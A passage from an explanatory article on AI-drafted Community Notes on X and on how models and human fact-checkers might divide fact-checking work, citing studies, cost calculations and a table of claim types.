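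Inviting people to improve the drafts has not solved the problem. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions made these notes more helpful, but only 1.8% met the standard for display, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the Grok notes had five raters or fewer, and only 40.9% of people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

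The low figure doesn't prove that collaboration makes notes worse. About three-quarters of the posts had no other note, so they may have been harder to check or less interesting to raters. But asking volunteers to write suggestions and then come back uses more of their attention, which is already scarce.

### Do people stop checking?

CJR found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of displayed notes in autumn 2025. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. A technical fault or a consistent bias in a few programs could now affect half of the corrections people see on X.

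Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. They interpret this as contributors seeing the AI note and being satisfied with it, but contributors could equally have given up. X's program submitted its note first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one, so a person often has to compete with a note that is already there.

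Their own figures suggest that notes by X's program replaced some notes by other writers. They report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026. If X's program still wrote 52% of them, as it did in June, all other writers produced about 11% fewer displayed notes than a year earlier. Some of those writers were also AI programs. But R Street Institute found that the number of notes people proposed was fairly steady up to March 2026. People may have kept writing as much as before while raters gave more of their attention to AI notes, or the decline may have come after March.

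A reviewer who stays may also become less careful. Ordinary readers in the July 2026 experiments moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when it was wrong, and reviewers who see a model's draft first may do the same. Suppose the model is wrong on 25% of a group of claims, and reviewers approve 80% of its wrong drafts. Even if they never make a correct draft wrong, 20% of the published verdicts will be wrong. If each mistake costs 100, review saves 5 per claim, which is what the review itself costs. The 10% error rate of a reviewer who works alone is the wrong figure for one who checks drafts.

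None of these studies measures how often professional fact-checkers approve a model's mistakes. An organisation could find out by having reviewers judge some claims before they see the model's draft, and by adding a few drafts with known errors to their queue.

### How models and fact-checkers could divide the work

Cameron Martel, a marketing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI is useful for responding to myths that fact-checkers have already debunked many times. Martel suggested that systems could refer breaking news and claims they can't easily verify to people. This fits the hand-over rule, since the model is rarely wrong about an old myth and a reviewer would add little.

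Models will continue to depend on fact-checkers. R Street Institute lists Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the sources AI notes cite most. If those organisations close because models can do the routine work, models will eventually have fewer fact-checks to draw on.

The strongest argument against handing a claim to people is that they may never answer. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but a note can't prevent reposts that have already happened. In R Street Institute's data, a tenth of the notes that got a decision took about two days or longer, and only about one in five AI notes got a decision.

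The hand-over rule can account for a shortage of reviewers. Suppose reviewers reach only one claim in five, and leaving a claim unanswered carries a loss of 40 because many people will go on believing it. With the earlier figures, handing over has an expected loss of 35 (a fifth of 15, plus four-fifths of 40), so the model should answer even if it has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the loss from leaving the claim unanswered is only 10, the model should say nothing whenever its chance of error is above 10%. A shortage of reviewers can therefore justify more automatic verdicts on a false health cure that is spreading fast, but not on a rumour that hardly anyone has seen.

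A model can often avoid choosing between giving a verdict and withholding it by publishing the evidence found so far, which gives readers something better than the original post while a person investigates.

The table below applies these considerations to common types of claim. Most of the tests behind it used models from before late 2026, so some entries may change.

| Type of claim | What the evidence supports | Main reason |
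|---|---|---|
| Old rumour with a published fact-check | Automatic verdict, with a link | Several chatbots corrected their answers once Full Fact's articles were online |
| Recent fact that nobody disputes, such as a new chief executive | Automatic verdict, with a date | With search, GPT-5.6 Luna was right on 97.5% of the statements it judged |
| Question with written rules and a past deadline | Automatic verdict, with spot checks | Agents were about 95% accurate but rarely noticed that a question was invalid |
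| Accurate statistic that may mislead | Draft for review | Fact-checkers themselves disagree most in the middle of the scale |
| Claim with good evidence on both sides | Draft for review, listing the evidence | GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on about three in ten |
| Recycled photo or video with an older copy online | Draft for review | The older copy is strong evidence, but models sometimes call real footage fake |
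| New photo or video with no earlier copy | Human decision | A failed search can't show whether it is genuine |
| Possible joke, satire or opinion | Human decision on whether to check it | AI programs often correct posts that don't need it |
| Death toll in the first days | Human decision; the model can report dated counts | Early counts change, and planted stories may appear first |
| Who carried out an attack | Human decision | Mistakes are costly, and official sources may have a stake in the answer |
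| Whether an attack was "reckless" | Human decision, limited to the factual parts | No evidence can settle which standard of care to apply |
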